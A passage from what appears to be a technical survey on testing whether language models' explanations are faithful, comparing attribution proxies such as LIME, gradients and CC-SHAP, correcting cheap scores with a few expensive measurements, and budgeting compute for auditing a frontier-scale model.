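Explanation X depends most on the same token as the answer, but its minor tokens rank in a different order. In explanation Y, all the tokens rank in the same order as for the answer, but the strongest influence is negative and comes from a token that hardly affected the answer.

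CC-SHAP uses cosine similarity, so a proxy for it should too. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because it varies more between explanations. For the 8B model on ECQA, the worst and best of five explanations averaged 0.05 and 0.32 by Spearman correlation under LIME, but 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity.

A wide spread can also arise by chance. Spearman correlations between unrelated rankings of 50 tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the best and worst of five would differ by about 0.33 on average. The observed gap of 0.27 is smaller. Some of it must reflect real differences, because training on the best and worst explanations raised LIME scores on new questions, but the size of the gap does not show how much.

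### Which of five explanations is best

Admoni and colleagues also checked whether LIME and gradients agree on the ranking of the five explanations for each answer. On 10,880 ECQA questions, they report a "Top-1" agreement of about 0.2 and a "Top-3" agreement of about 0.6, and call this moderate.

These figures are what random orderings would give. Two random rankings of five items have the same first item one time in five. The paper does not define the Top-3 figure. It most naturally means either the share of one method's top three that also appears in the other's, or how often one method's first choice is among the other's top three, and random rankings average 0.6 on both. With only five explanations, the two top threes always share at least one.

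Rounding could hide only a weak relationship between the two methods' scores. If the scores are normally distributed, even a Top-1 agreement of 0.25 would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.14. A reviewer who used gradients to find the explanation that LIME ranks highest would do little better than chance.

Noise within each method probably contributes to the disagreement. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured how stable such attributions are on ten inputs to a small language model. LIME's word ranking from 512 samples, close to the 500 that Admoni and colleagues used, correlated at only about 0.79 with its own ranking from 1,024 samples. Explanations of the same answer tend to be similar, so errors of this size could easily change which one ranks first. Repeating both methods on the same explanations would show how much of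 the disagreement is noise. The two sets of results also have different accuracies, so it would be worth confirming that both methods scored identical texts.

### Training on one attribution method

If two scores measure the same property, training a model to improve one should also improve the other. Admoni and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one output over another. For each question, they used the explanation with the highest Spearman score as the preferred output and the one with the lowest as the rejected output.

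Training on gradient scores from ECQA raised the 3B model's gradient score on new ECQA questions from 0.367 to 0.419, while its LIME score went from 0.194 to 0.192. Across both models, two training sets and two test sets, this training changed the average LIME score by between −0.005 and +0.004. The published error on each average was about 0.005.

Training a model on the gradient score can change how it ranks against other models. On ARC-Easy, the 3B model scored lower by gradients than the 8B model before this training and drew level after it, at 0.462 against 0.456 for the 8B model, which was not trained this way. The 3B model's LIME score barely moved, from 0.173 to 0.175. A developer could therefore use this training to erase a competitor's lead on the gradient score without visibly changing the LIME score.

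The researchers argue that each attribution method captures a different notion of importance. On this view, self-consistency has several dimensions, and evaluators should choose the method whose assumptions suit their purpose. Near-chance agreement on the best explanation is consistent with the lack of transfer, since pairs chosen by gradients would differ little from random pairs when measured with LIME.

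They also reject the possibility that training merely exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved too, by up to 92.8%, although training used only Spearman. This evidence is weak because both measures use the same attributions, so a quirk of LIME could raise both. The 92.8% increase is also only from about 0.011 to 0.021, on a scale that goes up to 1.

The two measures also do not always move together. When the researchers trained the 8B model on only the best explanations, without rejected ones for contrast, its Spearman score under LIME fell from 0.182 to 0.107, while its cosine score barely changed, from 0.081 to 0.082.

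### Transfer between different faithfulness tests

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of tests, using a framework called FaithMATE. The researchers sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, scored them with one test, trained the model on the results, and then ran all the other tests on it. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

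Four of the tests alter the written reasoning and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

- **Early Answering** cuts the reasoning off before its conclusion.
- **Adding Mistake** inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- **Filler Token** replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the first part and lets the model continue. Here the answer should stay the same.

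Another test changes the model's parameters to make it unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes. The sixth test is CC-SHAP, which the researchers used only for evaluation because it needed too much compute for training.

Training on one of the four text-based tests improved results on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the tests had nothing in common, about half of the cases would improve by chance, so the tests share something but are far from interchangeable. The clearest conflict was that training on Adding Mistake worsened results on Paraphrasing in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because Adding Mistake rewards a model for reacting to changes and Paraphrasing rewards it for ignoring them.

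Training on the parameter-based test transferred more reliably, improving the other five tests in 47 of 55 cases. Training on a text-based test improved the parameter-based one in 40 of 48 cases, but the size of the gain varied a lot. On LogiQA, training on Filler Token produced about 79% of the gain from training on the parameter-based test directly, while training on Early Answering produced only about 23%.

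CC-SHAP scores generally rose too, whichever test the researchers trained on. This is encouraging for proxy metrics, but two scores that move in the same direction when one model changes may still rank different models differently. The scores may also have risen for a reason other than faithfulness. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration, and a model that reasons its way to the right answer more often might do better on most of these tests.

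The relationship between the tests also varied by model. On OpenBookQA, transfer among the four text-based tests succeeded in 75% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 54% for Gemma 3 4B. Llama and Qwen are close in size, so size alone does not explain the difference between them.

Sun and colleagues also published scores for 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA: the original, four trained on one test each, and six that each merge two of the trained versions. Ranking these versions by each test gives the following Spearman correlations. For Paraphrasing, scores closer to zero are better.

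| | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.70 | 0.96 | −0.38 |
| Adding Mistake | | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| Filler Token | | | −0.51 |

Early Answering and Filler Token give almost the same ranking of the 11 versions, as expected, since both remove reasoning the model would otherwise use. Either could probably replace the other for comparing these versions. Paraphrasing gives nearly the opposite ranking to Adding Mistake, so the "most faithful" version by one metric would often score poorly on the other. The 11 versions share an original model and many trained components, so they are much weaker evidence than 11 separate models would be.

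### Rankings of several separate models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with two kinds of attribution, attention weights and gradients. An attribution's win rate is the share of random word sets that it beats. Ranking the models by win rate gives two rankings on each dataset, one for each kind of attribution. The table compares these rankings when the test deletes the remaining words.

| Dataset | Spearman correlation | Range of attention win rates | Best model by attention | Best model by gradients |
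|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.93 | 44–95% | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 |
| e-SNLI | 0.61 | 64–86% | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.1 |
| AG News | 0.50 | 48–71% | GPT-2 | Mistral |
| SST-2 | 0.38 | 45–68% | Qwen 2.5 | GPT-2 |

With seven models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation on IMDB does. The models' attention win rates also differ most on IMDB, so the change of method was less likely to alter their ranking there. On the other three datasets, the two attributions rank different models first.

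This experiment applies the same deletion test to two different explanations of each model, attention and gradients, so it is not quite a test of a proxy. But an evaluator who reports that one model's attributions are "more faithful" than another's should name the attribution method, because the models may rank differently under another method.

Delaunay compares leave-one-out (LOO), LIME and Kernel SHAP more directly. The models choose between fixed options and return a probability for each in a single forward pass, without generating text. To know which words mattered, Delaunay planted rules in the instructions, such as classifying a routine medical note as urgent if it contains "velvet" or "cobalt". The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were planted, across all cases where the model obeyed the rule. The results pool four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

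| Planted rule | LOO | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two words, both needed | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Two words, either enough | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Three words, any one enough | 64% | 57% | 100% |

These results confirm that redundancy is the main weakness of LOO, as the OR examples suggested. LOO still found most of the redundant words, probably because removing one of them lowered the probability slightly even though the answer stayed the same. An attribution can therefore rank the right words near the top while greatly understating their influence. This is acceptable for finding words, but not for computing scores that depend on the sizes of the values, such as CC-SHAP.

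LIME did worse than LOO when any of three words was enough, so sampling random combinations does not by itself solve the problem. On ordinary text, the differences were smaller and sometimes favored LOO. In invented medical notes, each with one or two sentences indicating the case's urgency, about 55% of LOO's top words fell in those sentences, compared with 48% for Kernel SHAP.

Delaunay ranks four of the models by two versions of Kernel SHAP, but none by LOO. One version explains the probability of the answer, and the other explains its log-odds. Both put the models in the same order on a deletion test. However, the test used only 24 inputs, the second and third models were almost tied on the log-odds version (0.544 vs. 0.543), and both versions use the same model runs.

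No published experiment appears to have computed LOO, gradient and Shapley versions of a single metric on several models and compared the resulting rankings. Compute is not an obvious obstacle. With the 100-token prompts and sampling from the earlier compute example, Shapley attributions for 500 items on each of five 8-billion-parameter models would take about 2.4 × 10^18 operations. A processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second would finish in less than 7 hours. Ten times as many samples per attribution would give a much better reference and take under three days.

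### A cheap score that separated faithful models from unfaithful ones

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, report the most favorable result for a gradient-based score. They tested the score against known differences in faithfulness rather than another proxy.

Researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences. One character might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The model saw only which option the character would choose. The researchers then asked it, in a separate conversation, how much weight it gave to each attribute. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between the reported weights and the weights inferred from the model's choices.

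The model learned to choose well much earlier in training than it learned to report its preferences accurately. At one checkpoint, its inferred preferences correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its faithfulness was only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers froze both checkpoints and, for each new character, trained a small add-on called an adapter on top of each. They kept the 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint described its preferences accurately. In these pairs, faithfulness was above 0.9 for the later model and below 0.3 for the earlier one.

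For each adapter, they used attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate how much each internal component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The attribution similarity is the cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates. It resembles CC-SHAP, but compares the contributions of internal components instead of input words. The attribution similarity averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference.

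The researchers then checked the estimates by intervening on the adapters. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's full effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in the faithful adapters, which fits the idea that the two tasks share weights. These results support the main claim without relying on the accuracy of any single gradient estimate.

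### Groups and individual models

The scores of the two groups overlap, with standard deviations of 0.26 for the faithful models and 0.10 for the unfaithful ones. If the scores are normally distributed and independent, the difference between the scores of a random faithful model and a random unfaithful one has a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of √(0.26² + 0.10²), or about 0.28. The faithful model would score higher about 82% of the time.

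That is too unreliable for judging a single model. With a pass mark of 0.20, about 30% of the faithful models would fail and 12% of the unfaithful ones would pass. Averages are much more reliable, since the average of five faithful models would exceed that of five unfaithful ones about 98% of the time.

A high score is more informative than a low one. Only about 2% of the unfaithful models should score above 0.28, compared with 59% of the faithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues likewise treat high similarity as good evidence of faithfulness, but low similarity as weak evidence against it. They suggest that a model with low similarity might still be describing its preferences correctly by some unrelated means.

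The 32 pairs are also less independent than they look, because every faithful model uses the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one uses the earlier checkpoint. The score could partly be detecting some other difference between the checkpoints. In a related test, the researchers used only the earlier checkpoint and compared 100 characters whose preferences it reported with varying accuracy. The correlation between attribution similarity and faithfulness was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. Selecting pairs with a large contrast in faithfulness probably matters less, since the difference in similarity was still 0.21 when the researchers dropped their selection rules and used 10 random pairs.

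The result also depended on how much compute the gradient estimate used. With one integration step, the difference between the groups was 0.06, and its interval included zero. With two or three steps it was 0.10, and with four it rose to 0.31, close to the 0.26 in the main analysis, which used seven. An evaluator who tried only one step would probably have concluded that the method does not work.

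## Correcting cheap scores with a few expensive measurements

An evaluator who can compute some reference scores can use them to correct the proxy's average. They can run the proxy on every output and the reference on a random subset, then add the subset's average error (reference minus proxy) to the proxy's overall average. Because the subset is random, its average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error across all outputs.

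*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this design its current name, but the idea is much older. Survey statisticians call it a difference estimator, or a regression estimator if the proxy gets a weight. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes the underlying algebra as classical.

### The formula and its variance

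Let *R* be the reference score and *P* the proxy score. The evaluator has *P* for all *N* outputs of a model and *R* for a random *n* of them.

corrected average = mean of *P* over all *N* outputs + mean of (*R* − *P*) over the *n* outputs

If *n* is a small part of *N*, the variance is approximately

Var(*P*)/*N* + Var(*R* − *P*)/*n*

A constant offset changes every difference by the same amount, so it does not affect this variance, and the correction removes the offset completely. Only errors that vary from output to output contribute to the variance.

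With a weak proxy, this simple version can be worse than using the *n* reference scores alone. If the two scores have the same spread, Var(*R* − *P*) is larger than Var(*R*) whenever their correlation *r* is below 0.5. The regression version avoids this by multiplying *P* by a weight, which the evaluator estimates from the subset. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance for the best weight, which in the notation above is

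Var(*R*)/*n* × [1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

When proxy scores are plentiful, *n*/*N* is close to zero and the expression in brackets is close to 1 − *r*². The evaluator then needs only about that fraction of the reference scores to get the same precision.

| Correlation *r* | Reference scores needed | Instead of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 455 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 375 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 255 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 95 |
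| 0.95 | 10% | 49 |

A correlation of 0.9 between the cheap and expensive scores reduces the number of expensive measurements needed about fivefold, but a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only a quarter. The relevant correlation is across one model's outputs, not pooled over several models.

The same correction can also work within a single attribution. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simpler function to the model's outputs on sampled subsets, computes that function's Shapley values, and then uses the remaining errors to correct them.

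### An example with two models

Suppose models A and B each have 2,000 outputs with proxy scores, and the evaluator computes the reference score for a random 50 of each model's outputs. Within each model, both scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The numbers are invented. The table uses the simple version of the correction, and its last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

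| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy average, 2,000 outputs | 0.310 | 0.340 | −0.030 (−0.036 to −0.024) |
| Reference average, 50 outputs | 0.305 | 0.280 | 0.025 (−0.014 to 0.064) |
| Average error in the 50 outputs | −0.010 | −0.070 | |
| **Corrected average** | **0.300** | **0.270** | **0.030 (0.011 to 0.049)** |

The proxy alone ranks B first, with a narrow interval that doesn't account for the proxy's bias. The 50 reference scores alone rank A first, but their interval includes zero. The corrected averages also rank A first, and their interval excludes zero.

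The interval follows from Var(*R* − *P*), which is 2 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.01 = 0.002. Each corrected average has a variance of 0.01/2,000 + 0.002/50 = 0.000045, so the standard error of the difference is √0.00009, or about 0.0095. Matching this precision with the reference alone would take about 220 outputs per model.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested such intervals on six machine translation datasets, with human ratings as the reference. The 95% intervals based only on an automatic judge contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

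Fifty measurements may be too few for the usual formulas if some scores are extreme. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed data, the standard test produced too many false positives in small samples. They suggest a permutation test as a safer alternative, although it assumes the score differences are symmetrically distributed.

### Why each model needs its own expensive sample

In the example, applying A's correction of −0.010 to B would give B 0.330 and leave it in first place. Pooling the two samples would also leave the models in the wrong order, because it subtracts the same 0.040 from both averages. Rankings reverse because the models' offsets differ, and detecting that difference requires a separate sample for each model.

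*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that more proxy scores cannot replace expensive measurements. For any rule that selects an option using only proxy scores, there are two situations with identical proxy scores but different best options. In at least one of them, the rule picks the wrong option at least half of the time.

The samples can still use the same prompts, and usually should. The evaluator then corrects the difference between the models' scores on each prompt, which removes variation due to prompt difficulty. In Gao and colleagues' data, using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of the corrected difference by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

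When the models share prompts, the saving depends on how well the proxy predicts the difference between them. Chen and colleagues point out that the proxy's correlation with this difference can be very different from its correlation with the reference within each model. A proxy that mostly reflects prompt difficulty could correlate well with the reference for both models but predict almost nothing about which model does better on a given prompt.

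### Corrected rankings of language models

*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to rankings based on human votes, with a language-model judge as the proxy. It ranks 12 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. The method gives each model a rank set, the range of positions consistent with the data.

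One study ranked 12 models using GPT-4's verdicts on 6,336 pairs of answers and human votes on 990 of those pairs. With GPT-4 alone, the most likely position differed from the one based on all the human votes for 7 models, including the top two. Correcting GPT-4's verdicts with the votes on the 990 pairs reduced this to 3. The rank sets from GPT-4 alone were narrower, which made them look more certain, but they were wrong more often.

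In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the method to platforms that use earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. They tested it on real answers from ten models, with another model simulating the users' votes. Each trial had 10,000 votes and 30,000 more prompts with only the judge's predictions. With votes alone, the method correctly established which model was best in 38% of trials when it chose pairs at random and in 52% when it focused on uncertain pairs. Adding the judge's predictions raised this to 74%.

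The gain was smaller for the full ranking. In a related experiment, the corrected scores put all ten models in the right order in 36% of trials, compared with 29% for votes alone. Identifying the best model can therefore take far fewer expensive measurements than ranking every model.

### When the proxy is not cheap enough

The savings so far ignore the cost of the proxy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best split of a budget between the two scores. If the proxy costs a fraction *c* as much as the reference and the correction uses the best weight, their result implies that the share of outputs to measure with the reference is

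√[*c*(1 − *r*²)/*r*²]

or all of them if this exceeds 1. The table applies the formula and compares the total cost with that of an equally precise estimate from the reference alone.

| Cost of proxy | Share to measure, *r* = 0.9 | Total cost, *r* = 0.9 | Share to measure, *r* = 0.5 | Total cost, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of reference | 5% | 28% | 17% | 84% |
| 10% | 15% | 52% | 55% | 105% |
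| 50% | 34% | 115% | 100% | 150% |

Token-level leave-one-out takes about half as many runs as CC-SHAP's Shapley estimate. Even if the two correlated at 0.9, correcting the leave-one-out scores would take more compute than skipping the proxy and calculating Shapley values for fewer outputs. Gradient times input takes about 1% of the compute for a one-token answer, so it is a much better candidate if it correlates well enough. But if the evaluator needs proxy scores for every output anyway, for example to flag bad explanations, the correction adds only the compute for the reference scores.

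### Correcting attribution patching

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang apply a similar correction to the internal components of one model. Attribution patching is the proxy, exact activation patching is the reference, and the aim is to improve the estimate for every neuron in a layer. For each prompt and layer, the method makes 256 exact measurements:

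1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimated effects and divide them into eight equal groups. Patch eight random neurons from each group, or 64 in total. This is the stratified pilot.
2. Find the median error of the pilot's estimates and add it to the estimate of every neuron without an exact measurement.
3. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and replace all 256 estimates with the exact values.

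The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. On indirect object identification (IOI) with Gemma-2-9B, correcting by the median reduced the average error by 17%, while correcting by the mean reduced it by only 5%. The correction helps when most of the remaining errors have the same sign, because if they were evenly split between positive and negative, the median would be near zero.

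The table shows how much the correction lowered the average error, compared with using the same running time for exact measurements of the largest estimates and no correction. The third task is subject-verb agreement.

| Model | IOI | Factual statements | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The gains come mostly from the thousands of neurons with small effects. On Gemma, both methods found the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so an evaluator looking for only the most important neurons would gain little. The improvement shrank to between 4% and 23% when the researchers recalculated the reference with higher numerical precision.

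Zhang, Zheng and Wang also tried learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the error for each measured head, and added it to that head's average estimated effect over 100 new prompts. On factual statements, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads in the two models, so a small share of the heads must have caused most of the error.

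Where the correction helped, it is projected to save enough compute to offset its initial use after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, checking the largest estimates directly was the better use of compute.

### Selection bias in the correction

The same study reports two failures. In the first, the researchers left out the random pilot and calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, which they had to measure anyway. This raised the average error in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. On IOI with Gemma-2-9B, the error was 1.93 times as high as with no correction.

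A correction suffers from selection bias when the measured items differ systematically from the items it is applied to. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons. The estimates for the 50 largest are too high by 0.20, and the other 950 are too low by 0.01. A random pilot would probably find that the median estimate is 0.01 too low, and adding 0.01 would correct the 950 almost perfectly. A correction learned from the top 50 would instead subtract 0.20 from each of the 950, leaving them 0.21 too low, an error 21 times as large as before.

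In the second failure, corrections from earlier prompts increased the error in Qwen2.5-7B's average effects on IOI by 52%. On each earlier prompt, the researchers had measured the heads with the largest estimates first, so many heads were measured only on prompts where they seemed unusually important. A head's average error on those prompts may differ from its average across all prompts. Correcting a head's average helps only if the correction has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the true average error.

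The researchers describe the 52% increase as consistent with selection bias, but they did not repeat the experiment with randomly chosen measurements to confirm the cause. The correction worked very well for factual statements, even though they selected those measurements in the same way. Biased selection therefore does not always ruin a correction, but researchers cannot tell from the biased sample whether it has.

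Selecting outputs causes the same problem. Ao and colleagues show that if reviewers check only the outputs that look doubtful and then average the results, the estimate can settle on the wrong value however many outputs they check. The remedy is to give every output a known, nonzero chance π of being measured and to weight each measured error by 1/π:

corrected average = mean over all outputs of [*P* + (*A*/π)(*R* − *P*)]

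Here *A* is 1 if the evaluator measured the output and 0 otherwise. A measured output that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten outputs.

Unequal chances of measurement can even make the correction more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best policy for estimating an average makes π proportional to the expected size of the proxy's error, and always measures the outputs with the largest expected errors. For gradient estimates, a reliability score could roughly indicate the expected error. In Ao and colleagues' synthetic tests, concentrating human reviews where the proxy was least reliable cut the total cost by about half compared with reviewing at a uniform rate.

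Every output's chance of selection should be well above zero, because an output selected with a 1% chance would count a hundred times and could dominate the result. Sargent and colleagues also prove that random sampling must continue throughout the evaluation. If the chance of comparing two models falls towards zero, the estimate of how often one beats the other cannot keep improving at the usual rate unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly.

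### Splitting the expensive sample

Estimating a model's average score and finding its worst outputs require different samples. If 20 of a model's 2,000 explanations are bad, a random sample of 50 will include none of them about 60% of the time. Sampling the outputs with the lowest proxy scores is a better way to find bad ones, but the proxy's average error on those outputs is a poor estimate of its average error on the rest. Correcting the average does not help find bad outputs, because it shifts all of a model's scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

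An evaluator can first work out how many random measurements the comparison between models needs, then use the rest to search the outputs with the lowest proxy scores. Suppose the evaluator can collect 100 reference scores per model and wants to estimate the gap between A and B to within 0.02. With the variances from the two-model example, this takes about 43 random outputs per model and leaves 57 for the search.

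The evaluator can use both groups in the average if each counts in proportion to the outputs it represents. For model B, this means measuring the 57 outputs with the lowest proxy scores and a random 43 of the other 1,943. If the reference average is 0.080 for the 57, and the corrected average for the rest is 0.276, the overall average is

(57 × 0.080 + 1,943 × 0.276) / 2,000 = 0.270

If the 43 random outputs also had a reference average of 0.276, averaging all 100 reference scores would give 0.164. Model B would look far worse than it is, only because the evaluator had searched for its worst outputs.

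In Zhang, Zheng and Wang's experiments on Gemma, random pilots of 32 or 64 out of 256 measurements captured most of the benefit, and increasing the pilot to 128 brought no consistent improvement. An evaluator worried about bad outputs that the proxy misses needs to choose a larger share of the measurements at random. Even if none of the 43 random outputs is bad, at 95% confidence up to about 130 of the unflagged outputs could still be bad.

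## Planning an audit of a frontier-scale model

An auditor with the developer's cooperation can run most of these methods at frontier scale, as long as the methods score passages of the prompt instead of single tokens. Access to the model's probabilities and activations may be harder to obtain than compute. Researchers have tested the proxies only on smaller models, so the auditor has to check them again on the model being audited.

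### A budget for a hypothetical model

Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, so this budget uses a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion active parameters. The auditor has 500 questions, each with a 2,000-token prompt divided into 40 passages of 50 tokens. The model writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before giving a short answer. The auditor wants to know whether the same passages influenced the reasoning and the answer.

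One forward pass over all 10,000 tokens takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^4 = 4 × 10^15 operations. The pass gives the probability of every token in the reasoning and the answer, so one set of masked runs is enough for both attributions. The GPU-hours below are calculated for a processor that sustains 10^14 operations per second, as in earlier examples.

| Method | Model runs per question | Operations for 500 questions | GPU-hours |
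|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, 2,000 tokens | 4,001 | 8.0 × 10^21 | 22,000 |
| CC-SHAP, 40 passages, 10 runs per passage | 400 | 8.0 × 10^20 | 2,200 |
| CC-SHAP, 40 passages, usual sample | 81 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 450 |
| Leave-one-out, 40 passages | 41 | 8.2 × 10^19 | 230 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 2 backward | 6.0 × 10^18 | 17 |
| Mixed design | Varies | 2.1 × 10^20 | 570 |

The mixed design computes gradient scores for all 500 questions and reference scores, from the 400-run version of CC-SHAP, for the 25 questions with the lowest gradient scores and a random 100 of the others. If the two scores correlate at 0.9 across questions, combining the random 100 reference scores with the gradient scores gives an average about as precise as 280 reference scores would alone, but only about as precise as 125 if the correlation is 0.5. Nobody knows the correlation for a model like this, so the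 auditor could start with 30 reference scores and drop the gradient method if the correlation is low.

At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the mixed design would cost about $1,700 and token-level CC-SHAP about $67,000. Neither is much for a frontier developer, but an outside group that pays for its own compute might not be able to afford token-level CC-SHAP.

The compute estimates depend most on the size of the parts. Scoring tokens instead of passages multiplies the compute for CC-SHAP by about 50, while taking 10 runs per passage instead of 2 multiplies it by 5. With 800 tokens of reasoning instead of 8,000, every figure in the table would fall by 72%. All the rows scale in proportion to model size and the number of questions.

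The GPU-hours are less certain than the operation counts because speed depends on how the run is organized. A recent GPU may sustain several times 10^14 operations per second on large batches, but a badly organized run can be far slower. Poor organization may explain why CC-SHAP took so long in Parcalabescu and Frank's study.

### Long reasoning and agent transcripts

Long reasoning adds computation even when the auditor scores only the prompt, because every masked run has to process the reasoning again. It also removes most of the benefit of caching, because Liu and colleagues' method can reuse only the activations before the removed passage. In the example, 80% of the text comes after the prompt, so caching would save only about 10% of the computation instead of half. Removing groups of passages first still reduces the number of runs. Testing eight groups of five passages, then each passage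 in the top two groups, takes 18 removals instead of 40.

An auditor who also wants to know which reasoning steps influenced the answer has another 160 passages to score, which raises leave-one-out from 41 runs per question to 201.

Keeping the reasoning fixed can hide part of the prompt's influence. Suppose the model copies a price from a passage into its reasoning. Removing the passage may hardly change the answer, because the price is still in the reasoning. To measure the passage's total effect, the auditor has to remove the passage and let the model write new reasoning. This takes much longer than a masked run because the model generates one token at a time. The auditor also needs several repeats because the reasoning varies at random.

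Agent transcripts are longer still. Suppose an auditor wants to know what led to the last action in a 200,000-token transcript divided into 400 passages. Leave-one-out takes 401 runs over the whole text, or 3.2 × 10^19 operations by the usual rule. At this length, the rule leaves out more than half of the compute, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with an internal width of 16,000, the total would be roughly 8 × 10^19 operations, or 230 GPU-hours, which is as much as leave-one-out takes for all 500 questions in the table. Caching is more useful here and could save up to half of the compute, since the action is short and comes at the end.

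### Memory and engineering for backward passes

Gradient times input needs the least compute in the table, but it is harder to set up than the methods that use only forward passes. A backward pass uses intermediate results from every layer. In a model with 100 layers and a width of 16,000, storing just one 16-bit vector per token in each layer takes 32 GB for 10,000 tokens, and 640 GB for the 200,000-token transcript. Each layer produces many such vectors per token, but the software can store one and recompute the rest, which adds about one forward pass to each backward pass.

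Software for serving models usually runs only forward passes, often with parameters compressed to low precision, so an auditor who needs gradients may have to use the developer's training software. In mixture-of-experts models, an ordinary gradient treats the choice of experts as fixed, so it misses the effect of any change that would send a token to different experts.

The gradient method in the table also treats the reasoning as a single output. Attributing each of the 8,000 reasoning tokens separately, as CC-SHAP does, would take about 1.9 × 10^19 operations per question, slightly more than token-level CC-SHAP.

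Correcting gradient estimates for curvature takes even more compute, because it needs a second backward pass. Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to active parameters, the correction would take roughly 60 to 700 GPU-hours per task on the hypothetical model, and more if that model has more attention heads.

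### The largest models tested

The table shows the largest models on which researchers have compared each method with its own reference score.

| Method | Reference | Largest model | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order gradient correction | Exact activation patching | Gemma-2-9B | Attention heads, 55 factual prompts |
| Correction from a few exact measurements | Exact activation patching | Qwen3-32B | Neurons in three layers, 10 to 40 groups of prompts per task |
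| Leave-one-out shortcuts (AttriBoT) | Exact leave-one-out | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | Answers to questions about supplied documents |

The mixed design depends on agreement between gradient scores and CC-SHAP. The table omits this pair because there appears to be no published test of it at any comparable size.

The hypothetical model has about 3 times as many active parameters as the largest model in the table and 22 times as many as the smallest. Applying these results to it assumes that the errors do not grow with size. So far the errors show no consistent trend with size, which is weak support for such a large extrapolation.

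Other differences may matter more than size. The models in the table are all dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The two patching studies scored only the next token, so they provide no evidence about reasoning that runs for thousands of tokens.

An auditor can avoid much of this extrapolation by testing the proxy on the audited model, which takes little compute for internal components. Patching 256 random neurons exactly on a 1,000-token prompt takes about 10^17 operations, or 17 minutes on one GPU. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 256 measurements covered 1% of the neurons in a layer of Qwen3-32B, and the whole procedure took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer. Measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy.

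### What each level of access allows

Each row of the table adds to the methods in the rows above it.

| What the auditor can obtain | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|
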